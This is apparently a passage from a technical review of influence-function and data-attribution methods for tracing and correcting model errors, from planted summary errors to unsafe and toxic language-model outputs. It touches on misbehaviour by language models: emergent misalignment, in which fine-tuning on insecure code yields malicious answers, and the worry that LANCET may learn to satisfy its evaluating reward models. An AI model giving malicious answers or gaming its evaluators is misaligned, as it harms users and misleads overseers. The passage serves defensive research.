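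The rankings were scored by average precision. For each faulty example, this is calculated by taking the share of faulty examples from the top of the ranking down to that one, and these shares are then averaged. A perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over the four kinds of error, Contrastive Error Attribution scored 0.93, BM25 0.13, a method based on the model's internal representations 0.04, TracIn 0.03 and a random order 0.008. TracIn stood in for influence functions in general because the version with a Hessian was too slow.

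For one of the swaps, London with Belfast, the contrast mattered most. Removing it cut the full method's score from 0.96 to 0.18. TracIn scored 0.02 on its own and 0.87 with the contrast and the classifier added, so ordinary gradient products were adequate once the query described the error precisely. The training steps added the remaining 0.09.

Other choices had smaller effects. For the swap of Wales with Scotland, using 15 errors instead of five raised the score without the classifier from 0.69 to 0.72. An early checkpoint worked better than the final one, which is consistent with the model gradually memorising the faulty summaries in its training data.

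### A correction for fitting error

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, planted the same four swaps in fine-tuning data for three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They argue that influence scores for a fine-tuned model are distorted by what the model already knew and by how far its training went. They call both distortions fitting error, and their method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), has three steps:

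1. Compute the scores after each pass through the fine-tuning data and average them.
2. Subtract the scores computed on the base model, before fine-tuning.
3. Take the contrast between outputs with and without the invented place name.

The second step subtracts an article's score on the base model from its score on the fine-tuned model, which removes similarity the base model had already learned. Suppose an ordinary article scores 5 on the base model and 6 after fine-tuning, while a faulty one scores 1 and then 4. The ordinary article has the higher score after fine-tuning, but the faulty one ranks higher after the subtraction because its score rose by 3 rather than 1.

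The table gives averages over the three models and four swaps. The first column is the percentage chance that a faulty example ranks above a sound one, so a random ranking scores 50. The second is the percentage of the top 500 examples that had the right kind of fault.

| Method | Faulty ranked above sound | Correct in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, normalised | 57.5 | 20.2 |
| TRAK | 61.1 | 23.3 |
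| Contrastive Error Attribution | 63.7 | 24.9 |
| BM25 | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| DDA | 89.6 | 68.2 |

Wu and colleagues report an average of 91.64 in their summary, which matches the figures for Llama 2 alone. On that model, with England and China swapped, omitting the subtraction of base-model scores reduced the share of correct results in the top 500 from 71 to 16 per cent, and omitting the averaging reduced it to 46 per cent.

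Wu and colleagues compared the methods on datasets of 1,000 samples for each kind of error. BM25 beat Contrastive Error Attribution in all 12 combinations of model and swap, reversing the earlier result. In the original tests, Contrastive Error Attribution ranked a faulty example above a sound one at least 97 per cent of the time. The larger models may partly explain the drop, since they contain far more knowledge before fine-tuning. But BM25 doesn't use the model and also did worse than in the original study, so the data or the queries must have been harder too. The results show that a nearly perfect score on planted errors may not carry over even to another version of the same test. Wu and colleagues did not test whether deleting the top-ranked examples improved the models.

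### Deleting natural errors

Ladhak and colleagues ran that test on two datasets with naturally occurring errors. The first consists of *New York Times* articles with summaries written for an archive. These summaries often begin with the journalist's name, which the article text omits. The name may well be right, but a model trained on such summaries learns to name someone it can't identify from the article. For example, the trained model named Ben Brantley as the writer of a review of the play *Snakebit* that the archive's summary attributes to Peter Marks.

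Ladhak and colleagues took 20 summaries with invented names, removed the names by hand, and ranked the training set. They deleted the 20,000 or 50,000 top-ranked examples and retrained. For comparison, they deleted every example in which a name-recognition program found a person in the summary but not in the article. ROUGE-L in the table measures word overlap with the archive's summary.

| Method of deletion | Examples deleted | Summaries with invented names, % | ROUGE-L |
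|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05 | 44.54 |
| Name-recognition program | 23,000 | 7.14 | 44.94 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86 | 41.16 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81 | 43.67 |
| Representation-based method | 50,000 | 14.27 | 43.11 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.90 | 43.82 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.24 | 42.51 |

Deleting 50,000 examples reduced the rate of invented names by about 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the best of the other ranking methods. The resulting model no longer named a reviewer for *Snakebit*, but the model cleaned with the name-recognition program still credited Stephen Holden.

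The improvement came with somewhat worse summaries, as measured by a two-point drop in ROUGE-L. The score rose slightly after deletion with the name-recognition program. The larger deletion removed more than twice as many examples as that program had flagged, so it probably discarded many sound summaries. A model can also invent fewer names by mentioning fewer people, and the table does not show how many correct names it left out.

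The second dataset, E2E, pairs structured facts about restaurants with written descriptions, up to 40 per cent of which omit or add a fact. Deleting the examples that Contrastive Error Attribution identified from only five corrected errors reduced the rate of semantic errors from 6.08 to 2.76 per cent. Deleting the same number of examples using TracIn reduced it to 5.08 per cent, and using rules that other researchers had written after studying hundreds of examples reduced it to 1.43 per cent. After the deletions, the model's descriptions also matched the human ones slightly better. These results are stronger evidence of practical value than any retrieval score because they measure what the retrained model does.

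### Where planted errors flatter a method

The same rankings were much less accurate on natural errors than on planted ones. The table gives average precision for each kind:

| Errors | Random order | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive Error Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in XSum | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Invented names, *New York Times* | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Semantic errors, E2E | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

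The *New York Times* figure is probably too low because the name-recognition program used to label faulty examples missed names such as Joanne Starkey and Jon Pareles, which the ranking had correctly picked out. These misses can't account for the whole difference.

Planted swaps suit this method unusually well because a single rule produced all the faulty summaries of a given kind, and the corrected outputs reverse exactly that rule. The classifier can succeed by learning that an article about England should not have a summary about China. Natural errors vary more, and a handful of corrected outputs may represent only some of them.

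Random label flips are also easier to detect than most human mistakes. A person is more likely to confuse a 3 with an 8 than with a 1, and the model also gives that kind of wrong label a relatively high probability. Pruthi and colleagues accounted for this by choosing plausible wrong labels instead of random ones.

Planting errors in the training data also guarantees that faulty examples cause the model's mistakes. A natural error may instead come from a misleading pattern in correct examples, as in the work of Han and colleagues. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether deleting examples would help in such cases, and that their method may be less useful for clean, carefully prepared datasets.

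### Pruning preference data

Human preferences are even harder to check, because two people can reasonably disagree. Developers use them to train reward models, which score a language model's answers and guide its further training. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of such data is noisy.

The researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, each labeled with the one people preferred. Low-rank fine-tuning left about 1.2 million trainable parameters. They estimated the inverse-Hessian-vector product for 100 validation pairs with conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations. Then they averaged each training pair's influence over the 100 validation pairs, deleted the most harmful training pairs and retrained from the original model.

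Deleting 10 per cent of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent, the largest gain at any level of deletion, but the gain was not statistically significant. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone. At that level, deleting pairs by influence did better than deleting them at random or by gradient similarity. Deleting 15 per cent left accuracy about the same as with the full data, so a developer could save some training time, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a better reward model.

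The set-up may have made the method perform worse. To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias left out the texts that the summaries described. Without them, a well-founded preference for the more accurate summary can look arbitrary. They also drew a new batch of 20 examples at each conjugate-gradient step, which may have made the scores noisy because the matrix is supposed to stay the same throughout.

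Gradient similarity was no better than chance at choosing harmful pairs to delete, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Deleting the 30 per cent of pairs it ranked most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the same share by influence left accuracy at about 56 per cent. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful examples because these conflict with what the model learned from the rest of the data. They used only one small dataset, so a developer pruning another would do well to compare both rankings with random deletion first.

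## Can further training on ranked examples correct a model?

Deleting harmful examples helps only after the model is retrained, and it does little to fix errors that come from correct but one-sided data. A developer can instead keep the trained model and take a few more gradient steps on examples that help with the cases it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues tried this with FastIF. The fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed is less of a problem over so few steps.

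### One gradient step in place of retraining

Giving an example z extra weight ε and retraining shifts the parameters by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian. An ordinary gradient step on z shifts them by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. FastIF argues in its appendix that one step on z would therefore approximate retraining with the extra weight if the learning rate were the matrix εH⁻¹. Computing the inverse Hessian for every update takes too long, so Guo and colleagues replace the matrix with a single number.

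That replacement is the least rigorous part of the argument, because it drops the curvature that determined the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The query's gradient is (1, 0.2) and the training example's is (−1, 1). The influence score is −(1 · 1 · −1 + 0.2 · 100 · 1) = −19, so the example looks very helpful. But an ordinary step on it changes the query's loss by about −η(1 · −1 + 0.2 · 1) = +0.8η, which is an increase. Ranking by gradient similarity would match an ordinary step. Guo and colleagues compared their helpful examples with random ones, harmful ones and the anchors, but not with examples ranked by gradient similarity.

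The gap between influence scores and retraining results matters less when the aim is to change an existing model. A more practical problem is that the scores hold only near the parameters used to compute them. For this reason, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which tests rewriting the responses in influential examples, avoids comparing scores from different checkpoints. A ranking can also go out of date as training continues, so FastIF makes a new one after every step.

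### FastIF's correction loop

The anchor examples are labelled validation examples of the kind the model gets wrong. The program repeats these steps 10 times:

1. Draw 10 anchor examples.
2. Use FastIF to rank candidate training examples by their influence on the anchors.
3. Take one gradient step on 10 helpful examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

The whole correction uses at most 100 anchors and 100 training examples, and its effect is measured on a separate test set. The candidates can come from the original training data or from a new labelled dataset. The formula also applies to new examples, because adding one to the training set is the same as raising its weight from zero.

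The main test was HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues built in 2019. Its 30,000 test pairs fall into three groups:

| Group | Second sentence | A pair without entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Uses only words from the first | The judge was thanked by the lawyer. / The judge thanked the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | Is an unbroken run of words from the first | The judge near the lawyer slept. / The lawyer slept. |
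| Constituent | Is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the judge slept, the lawyer left. / The judge slept. |

Half the pairs in each group are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 per cent. A BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scores only slightly higher.

Guo and colleagues also used ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool trained models. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points. The last column, the gain from training directly on the anchors, is the gain from helpful examples minus the reported difference between the two.

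| Test set | Source of the helpful examples | Gain from helpful examples | Gain from the anchors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MultiNLI (original training data) | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| HANS | HANS training set (new data) | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| ANLI | ANLI training set (new data) | 2.7 | 1.0 |

On HANS, further training on examples the model had already seen helped about as much as training on new ones written for the purpose, so MultiNLI seems to contain pairs that counter the shortcut, but too few to have much effect in ordinary training. Helpful examples from MultiNLI did better than random ones, and harmful ones lowered accuracy. Random examples from the new data also worked reasonably well, so part of those gains came from the data rather than the ranking.

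### Lower loss without more correct answers

Accuracy on the lexical-overlap group of HANS did not improve, although the loss fell. Influence scores estimate loss, and a model can assign a higher probability to the correct label without choosing it. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the loss falls from 3.9 to 1.2, but with two labels the model still chooses the wrong one. If the 5.8-point gain is a plain average over the three groups, the other two must have gained an average of nearly 9 points.

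The method failed more completely on Amazon-WILDS, where the model predicts star ratings from product reviews. The test reviews in this dataset differ systematically from the training reviews. Guo and colleagues increased the number of anchors and training examples to 50 each per step. Training on harmful examples still made the model worse, but training on helpful ones had little effect. Training directly on the anchors also had little effect, so they suspected that the anchors did not represent the test reviews well.

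The need for good anchors limits the method, since a developer must already know what kind of case fails and have correct labels for some of those cases. Guo and colleagues reserved 1 per cent of the HANS test pairs as anchors, or about 100 pairs per group. Ten rounds of 10 anchors use about that many pairs, so the method needs more labelled examples than the 10 used in each round. A developer with 100 labelled failures could also train on them for longer than the comparison allowed, which might close some of the gap.

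In some settings the anchors are easy to collect. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes a model on worked solutions and compares its answers to a set of mathematics problems before and after. The problems the model got right only after fine-tuning, and those it got right only before, then serve as queries for ranking the worked solutions.

Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only three times. Three runs are enough to make the larger gains on HANS believable, especially since helpful and harmful examples moved accuracy in opposite directions, but they are weak evidence for the 1.7-point advantage over the anchors on ANLI.

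### HILDIF and a person who checks the ranking

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) is the closest thing to an independent replication, but it adds a person between the ranking and the further training. The person sees each anchor beside its most helpful training examples and rates their similarity from 1 to 5, where "similar" means that both pairs could lead the model to use the same shortcut. For each point of the rating, the program makes 10 reworded copies of the training example (50 for a rating of 5), using synonyms and translation into another language and back. The model then trains on these copies.

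They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI and used five anchors from the MultiNLI validation set, with a single round of ranking. They either drew the anchors at random or picked pairs that showed the lexical-overlap or subsequence pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the HANS pairs without entailment, with 20 training examples per anchor:

| Further training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
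|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.30 | 5.74 |
| Random anchors, no ratings or copies | 1.12 | 1.29 | 5.99 |
| Random anchors, ratings and copies | 2.06 | 4.20 | 19.21 |
| Chosen anchors, no ratings or copies | 4.01 | 2.61 | 13.13 |
| Chosen anchors, copies without ratings | 3.76 | 4.01 | 32.34 |
| Chosen anchors, ratings and copies (HILDIF) | 20.76 | 18.80 | 41.58 |

The second row, which Zylberajch and colleagues describe as FastIF's own algorithm, shows almost no improvement. But the conditions were much less favourable than in the original experiment. Guo and colleagues drew their anchors from HANS and used 100 over ten rounds. Zylberajch and colleagues used five random MultiNLI pairs in one round, and such pairs rarely expose the shortcut. The result is more like the failure on Amazon-WILDS than evidence against the gains on HANS, because the anchors in both failures probably didn't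 represent the problem.

The ratings made a large difference with chosen anchors, particularly for lexical overlap, but little difference with random anchors, perhaps because the person often couldn't tell whether two pairs shared a relevant shortcut. Using human ratings as a check is consistent with Sindlinger and colleagues' finding that top-ranked examples do not always have the property behind the output.

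HILDIF also made the model worse at recognising real entailments. Accuracy on them fell from 99.6 to 92.7 per cent for the lexical overlap group and from 99.0 to 90.8 per cent for the constituent group. Averaged over all three groups and both labels, accuracy still rose from 51.1 to about 60.6 per cent, but the corrected model was wrong on most pairs without entailment. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to its original level.

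A single expert gave all the ratings and had to know which shortcut to look for. Every configuration also took its examples from FastIF, so the results do not show whether the expert would have done as well with a list of nearest neighbours. Such a list would take far less time to produce than the seven minutes per anchor that FastIF took on the processor used in the experiments.

Other methods use influence to find doubtful labels for a person to check. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, which finds the training examples that lead a model to flag a new label as doubtful. The person can then correct the new example, the old ones or both. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence to select automatically assigned labels for annotators to check, and also feeds influence back into a classifier's training.

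### Influence tuning

If the developer can name the misleading feature, they can make influence scores part of the training objective. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) is based on the idea that a feature irrelevant to the task should not affect which training examples influence a prediction. Suppose a model should classify sentences by length, but most of the long sentences in its training data begin with "Positive." For a long query with that prefix, long training sentences that have the prefix should be about as influential as those that don't. If they are much more influential, the model is probably using the prefix.

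The program takes one training example as the query and samples two small groups with the same label. Group A shares the query's misleading feature and group B doesn't. The influence loss is

J = (average score in A − average score in B)²

where each score is the cosine between the gradients of the training example and the query. Training alternates between ordinary steps, which lower the loss on the labels, and steps that lower J. Since the scores are made of gradients, lowering J requires derivatives of gradients, and therefore products with Hessians.

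A faster version uses only the last layer's parameters for the shared label. The gradient for these parameters is (p − 1)h, where p is the probability of the correct label and h is the model's final representation of the text. Dividing this gradient by its length gives −h/‖h‖, so the cosine between two examples' gradients equals the cosine between their representations. This version, which Han and Tsvetkov call embedding tuning, needs only ordinary gradients.

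They tested both versions on BERT-base with two datasets. In TextLen, the prefix matched the sentence's length in 90 per cent of the 1,500 training examples but only half of the test examples. In MSGS, the model must judge whether the main verb ends in "-ing", while the position of "the" and "a" gives the right answer for 99.7 per cent of the training sentences and 66.7 per cent of the test sentences. The baseline, adversarial training, penalises a model if a second classifier can recover the misleading feature from its representations. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

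| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| Influence tuning | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the prefix | 85.0 | – |

Influence tuning recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the prefix in TextLen, and embedding tuning recovered about 70 per cent. The gap between the two groups' scores fell almost to zero after each round of influence steps, but some of it returned during the ordinary steps that followed. By the end the gap was 0.035, compared with 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning.

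The method needs labels for both the task and the misleading feature. When Han and Tsvetkov provided these labels for only 5 to 20 per cent of the training examples, accuracy remained higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, but several results were lower than with adversarial training using all the labels. The averages exclude up to two of the five runs in a setting because those runs failed to fit the training data. A developer would notice such a failure and could start again. Accuracy on MSGS also varied erratically, and was 93.6 per cent with half the labels but only 88.2 per cent with all of them.

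### LANCET's loss

LANCET, from Zhang and colleagues, applies further training to language models that write unsafe responses. It uses those responses as queries. A word search first narrows the training data, and LinFAC then scores the remaining examples. An example is supporting if giving it more weight would make the unsafe response more likely, and opposing if giving it more weight would make the response less likely. LANCET trains the model to give less probability to the supporting examples and more to the opposing ones, while keeping its behaviour steady on examples with almost no influence.

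Let r be the probability that the corrected model gives to a training response, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. Let I be the example's score, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and positive for supporting examples. For a supporting example z⁺ and an opposing example z⁻, define

u = I(z⁺) log r(z⁺) + I(z⁻) log r(z⁻)

LANCET then minimises

E[log σ(u)] + E[r − log r − 1] + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

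where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and θₛ is the original model's parameters. The first average covers pairs of influential examples and the second covers uninfluential ones. Suppose the scores are 0.8 and −0.6, and the corrected model halves the probability of the supporting response and doubles that of the opposing one. Then u falls from 0 to −0.97, and the first term falls from −0.69 to −1.29. The second term is zero when r = 1 and rises in either direction, to 0.31 at r = 2 and 0.19 at r = ½. Together with the penalty on distance, it makes the objective resemble the proximal Bregman response function.

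The first term adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. LANCET treats the influence ranking as the preference, so its pairs usually have different prompts. This weakens the theoretical justification, because DPO's derivation relies on a prompt-dependent quantity that cancels only if both responses have the same prompt. Unlike DPO's gradient, which shrinks once the model clearly prefers the right response, the slope of log σ(u) in LANCET's first term rises towards 1 as u becomes more negative. Only the other two terms stop the correction from going too far.

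An opposing example may also be unsafe itself. For instance, raising the probability that a model recommends robbing a bank may lower the probability that it recommends selling drugs. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar queries and scoring examples against each group. On new prompts, grouping lowered the harm score from 0.657 to 0.587 on a scale of 0 to 1. On the queries themselves, scoring examples against one query at a time worked slightly better.

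### What LANCET changed

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 39,819 safe responses and 1,890 unsafe ones. They chose 92 of the resulting outputs as queries, favouring those that had become most harmful, and then trained the model for up to 4,000 further steps. Two baselines trained the model on GPT-4o's corrected responses to the queries, one by ordinary fine-tuning and the other by DPO, and both also replayed general data. Several unlearning methods instead lowered the probability of selected unsafe texts. Reward models scored helpfulness, and similar models called cost models scored harm. The last column is a rating from 1 to 7 of the responses to the queries.

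| Model | Harm, queries | Harm, new prompts | Helpfulness, new prompts | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the unsafe data | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.474 | 3.12 |
| Retrained without it | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.449 | 4.70 |
| Fine-tuned on corrections | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.478 | 4.12 |
| DPO on corrections | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.481 | 4.64 |
| Simple unlearning | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.035 | 1.41 |
| Unlearning with an EK-FAC ranking | 0.685 | 0.683 | 0.472 | 3.94 |
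| LANCET | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.510 | 5.82 |

Training on the corrected responses fixed many of the known failures but barely changed the model's behaviour on new prompts. LANCET improved results on both. Similarly, FastIF's helpful examples did better than the anchors alone. Simple unlearning had the lowest harm scores only because the model then produced chaotic text.

LANCET had a lower harm score on new prompts than the model retrained without the unsafe data, but the difference may be noise, given 91 new prompts and a spread of about 0.04 between runs. On two other datasets, with Llama 2 7B and OPT-2.7B, LANCET's harm score was within about 0.01 of the retrained model's in every case. Matching the retrained model would be useful because LANCET avoids the retraining.

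The side effects were modest. On BeaverTails, one of those datasets, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts test text) rose by 9 per cent for OPT and 7 per cent for Llama 2. OPT also became somewhat less helpful, and Llama 2 slightly more helpful. The variety of Llama 3.1's responses stayed about the same or improved. *Steering by Influence* (2026) instead uses influence to weight the data for activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its parameters.

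A further test on BeaverTails separated the ranking from the correction step. The table gives harm scores, with helpfulness in brackets:

| Ranking and further training | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Word search, unlearning | 0.201 (0.531) | 0.221 (0.613) |
| EK-FAC, unlearning | 0.158 (0.562) | 0.194 (0.664) |
| EK-FAC, LANCET's loss | 0.161 (0.603) | 0.170 (0.688) |
| LinFAC, unlearning | 0.134 (0.548) | 0.184 (0.597) |
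| LinFAC, LANCET's loss | 0.131 (0.597) | 0.165 (0.722) |

Influence rankings reduced harm more than word search did, so the scores captured more than shared vocabulary. LANCET's loss reduced harm further only on Llama 2, but it preserved more helpfulness on both models. Zhang and colleagues tried this loss only with the two influence rankings, and it might work equally well with pairs that a safety classifier selects.

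LANCET also computes its ranking once and reuses the scores throughout training. These scores become less accurate for the current model as its parameters move away from θₛ. FastIF avoids this problem by ranking the examples again after each step.

The largest doubt concerns the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues used reward and cost models to choose the queries, select the best checkpoint and judge the results, so LANCET may have learned to satisfy these particular models. The human ratings offer a partial check, but Zhang and colleagues were the raters. The training data was also certain to contain a cause for LANCET to find, as with other planted errors.

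## Can unwanted behaviour be corrected by changing the training data that influence picks out?

Zhang and colleagues used LANCET to correct unsafe responses whose source they knew, because they had put unsafe examples into the training data. Many unwanted behaviours have no such source. A model may write insults because insults are scattered through ordinary web text. It may answer a question that has no known answer because nearly every response in its fine-tuning data answers the question asked. These examples need not be mislabelled. To trace such a behaviour, a developer needs a query that represents many outputs at once, and must then decide what to do with the highest-ranked examples.

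### Turning a behaviour into a query

The usual method is to collect sample outputs that show the behaviour and average their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives them. For M prompts x_j with sample responses y_j, each T_j tokens long, the average is

f(θ) = (1/M) Σ_j (1/T_j) log p(y_j | x_j, θ)

Dividing by T_j stops long responses from dominating. Log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so the influence formula applies with −f in place of the query's loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the program needs only one inverse-Hessian-vector product for the whole set.

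Averaging also cancels much of what is specific to each sample. Suppose two toxic outputs have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first entry reflects their toxicity and the second their subject matter. The average is (1, 0), leaving only the toxicity. The average also keeps anything else the samples share, such as punctuation, common words or a stock phrase.

### IF-Guide and the penalty on toxic tokens

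The simplest use of such a query is to delete the training documents that most promote the behaviour. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried this with toxicity. They first took queries from the model's own outputs, but the toxic ones were too rare and too similar to one another. They instead used completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and completions, keeping those that the toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents with EK-FAC, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained from scratch.

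Removing up to 10 per cent of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of it lowered toxicity by 33 per cent, but perplexity rose by 21 per cent and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 per cent. Halving any training set would cause some of that damage.

Their method, IF-Guide, changes both the ranking and the intervention. It subtracts the average gradient on harmless completions, which removes the effect of words common to both kinds of text. It also scores single tokens, since most of a document that contains an insult is usually harmless. Let g_tox and g_safe be the average gradients of the loss on toxic and harmless completions. The score of a token t is

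S(t) = (g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t)

with the sign arranged so that a high score marks a token that promotes toxicity. Tokens in the top 1 per cent are candidates. To avoid stray ones, the program ranks each document by the number of candidates it contains and by the sum of their scores. It scales both measures to between 0 and 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are. A document with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.18, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.5. Working down this list, the program selects each candidate and one neighbour on either side, until it has 2 per cent of all the tokens in the training set.

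Training then minimises

−Σ_{t not selected} log p(t) + λ Σ_{t selected} log p(t)

With λ = 0, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but does not learn to produce them. With λ = 1, the setting Coalson and colleagues chose, training lowers the probability of those tokens. The penalty has no lower bound, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. For λ above 1, the models repeated tokens endlessly.

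The table gives results for Pythia-1B. For each prompt, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale of 0 to 1. Reward-augmented decoding uses a second model to steer the original model's choice of words and leaves the original model unchanged.

| Method | Highest toxicity in 25 completions | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
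| None | 0.585 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| Removing documents with banned words | 0.458 | 18.5 | 49.8 |
| Removing documents that Detoxify flags | 0.375 | 18.6 | 49.1 |
| DPO on human preferences | 0.437 | 19.1 | 54.4 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.162 | – | 52.2 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 | 46.4 |
| IF-Guide with reward-augmented decoding | 0.038 | – | 47.4 |

IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity of any single method, but perplexity rose by 19 per cent, and by 29 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues also applied the penalty to models that had already been trained. Training these models on up to 800 million further tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 3 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by no more than 0.5 per cent.

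A test on Pythia-410M separates the effect of the ranking from that of the penalty. Toxicity was 0.57 without any defence and 0.14 with the full method. Skipping the selected tokens without penalising them (λ = 0) reduced it to 0.30, compared with 0.36 for removing documents that Detoxify flagged. So well over half of the improvement required no penalty. However, the result was sensitive to small changes in the number of neighbouring tokens included. Toxicity was 0.44 with none and 0.48 with two on each side.

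The evaluation scored outputs with Detoxify, the same classifier IF-Guide used to choose its toxic queries, which favours IF-Guide over methods that never used Detoxify. Under another classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, IF-Guide reduced Pythia-1B's score from 0.548 to 0.245. This improvement was smaller than under Detoxify, but the score was still slightly better than the 0.286 from reward-augmented decoding. More seriously, no baseline applies IF-Guide's penalty to text selected by a toxicity classifier, so it is uncertain how much a developer gains from computing influence.

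Influence scores can be computed with a different model from the one being corrected. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one processor, while Pythia-160M took 7.5 hours with lower numerical precision and larger batches. Replacing one scoring model with another changed toxicity by at most 0.044.

### Concept Influence and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. The training data that caused a malicious answer is hard to identify from sample outputs, because the two may share no subject or vocabulary.

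Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the probability of the sample output with a direction inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Earlier work had found directions in these lists that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Let v be such a direction and a(q) the activations on a query q. The score of a training example z is

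−∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Concept Influence estimates how much extra weight on a training example z would strengthen the trait in the model's activations. It still needs queries, but their exact wording matters less than it does for ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's most misaligned answers as queries. One gave advice on violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy law. For that answer, ordinary influence functions favoured training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence favoured examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

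Two cheaper methods use the same direction without any gradients. The vector filter scores a training example by v · a(x, y), which measures how strongly its prompt x and response y express the trait. Projection difference subtracts the same measure for the response y′ that the model would have given before fine-tuning:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The vector filter ranks training examples by the measurement of the training response, while projection difference first subtracts the measurement of the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose one training response measures 3 and the model's own measures 2.8, while another measures 2 and the model's own measures 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher because it would change the model more. Kowal and colleagues derive both methods from Concept Influence by replacing the Hessian,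 and then the matrices that connect parameters to activations, with the identity matrix. This derivation shows how the methods are related, but the replacements are so drastic that it doesn't show that their rankings will agree. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to approximate the curvature.

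In the main experiment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was sound and half misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones, retrained the models, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for the unwanted trait.

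Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered Qwen's "evil" rating in every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model worse than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset produced a rating near 1, and the selected subset produced a rating about ten times as high. The methods that need less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. On the sycophancy ratings, projection difference did best for opinions and medical advice.

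Kowal and colleagues also used OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. The vector filter, the simplest method, therefore did best on realistic data. But the ratings differ by less than two points out of 100, and they generally rose with the amount of training, so using less data may explain part of the reduction.

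### Behaviours that survive filtering

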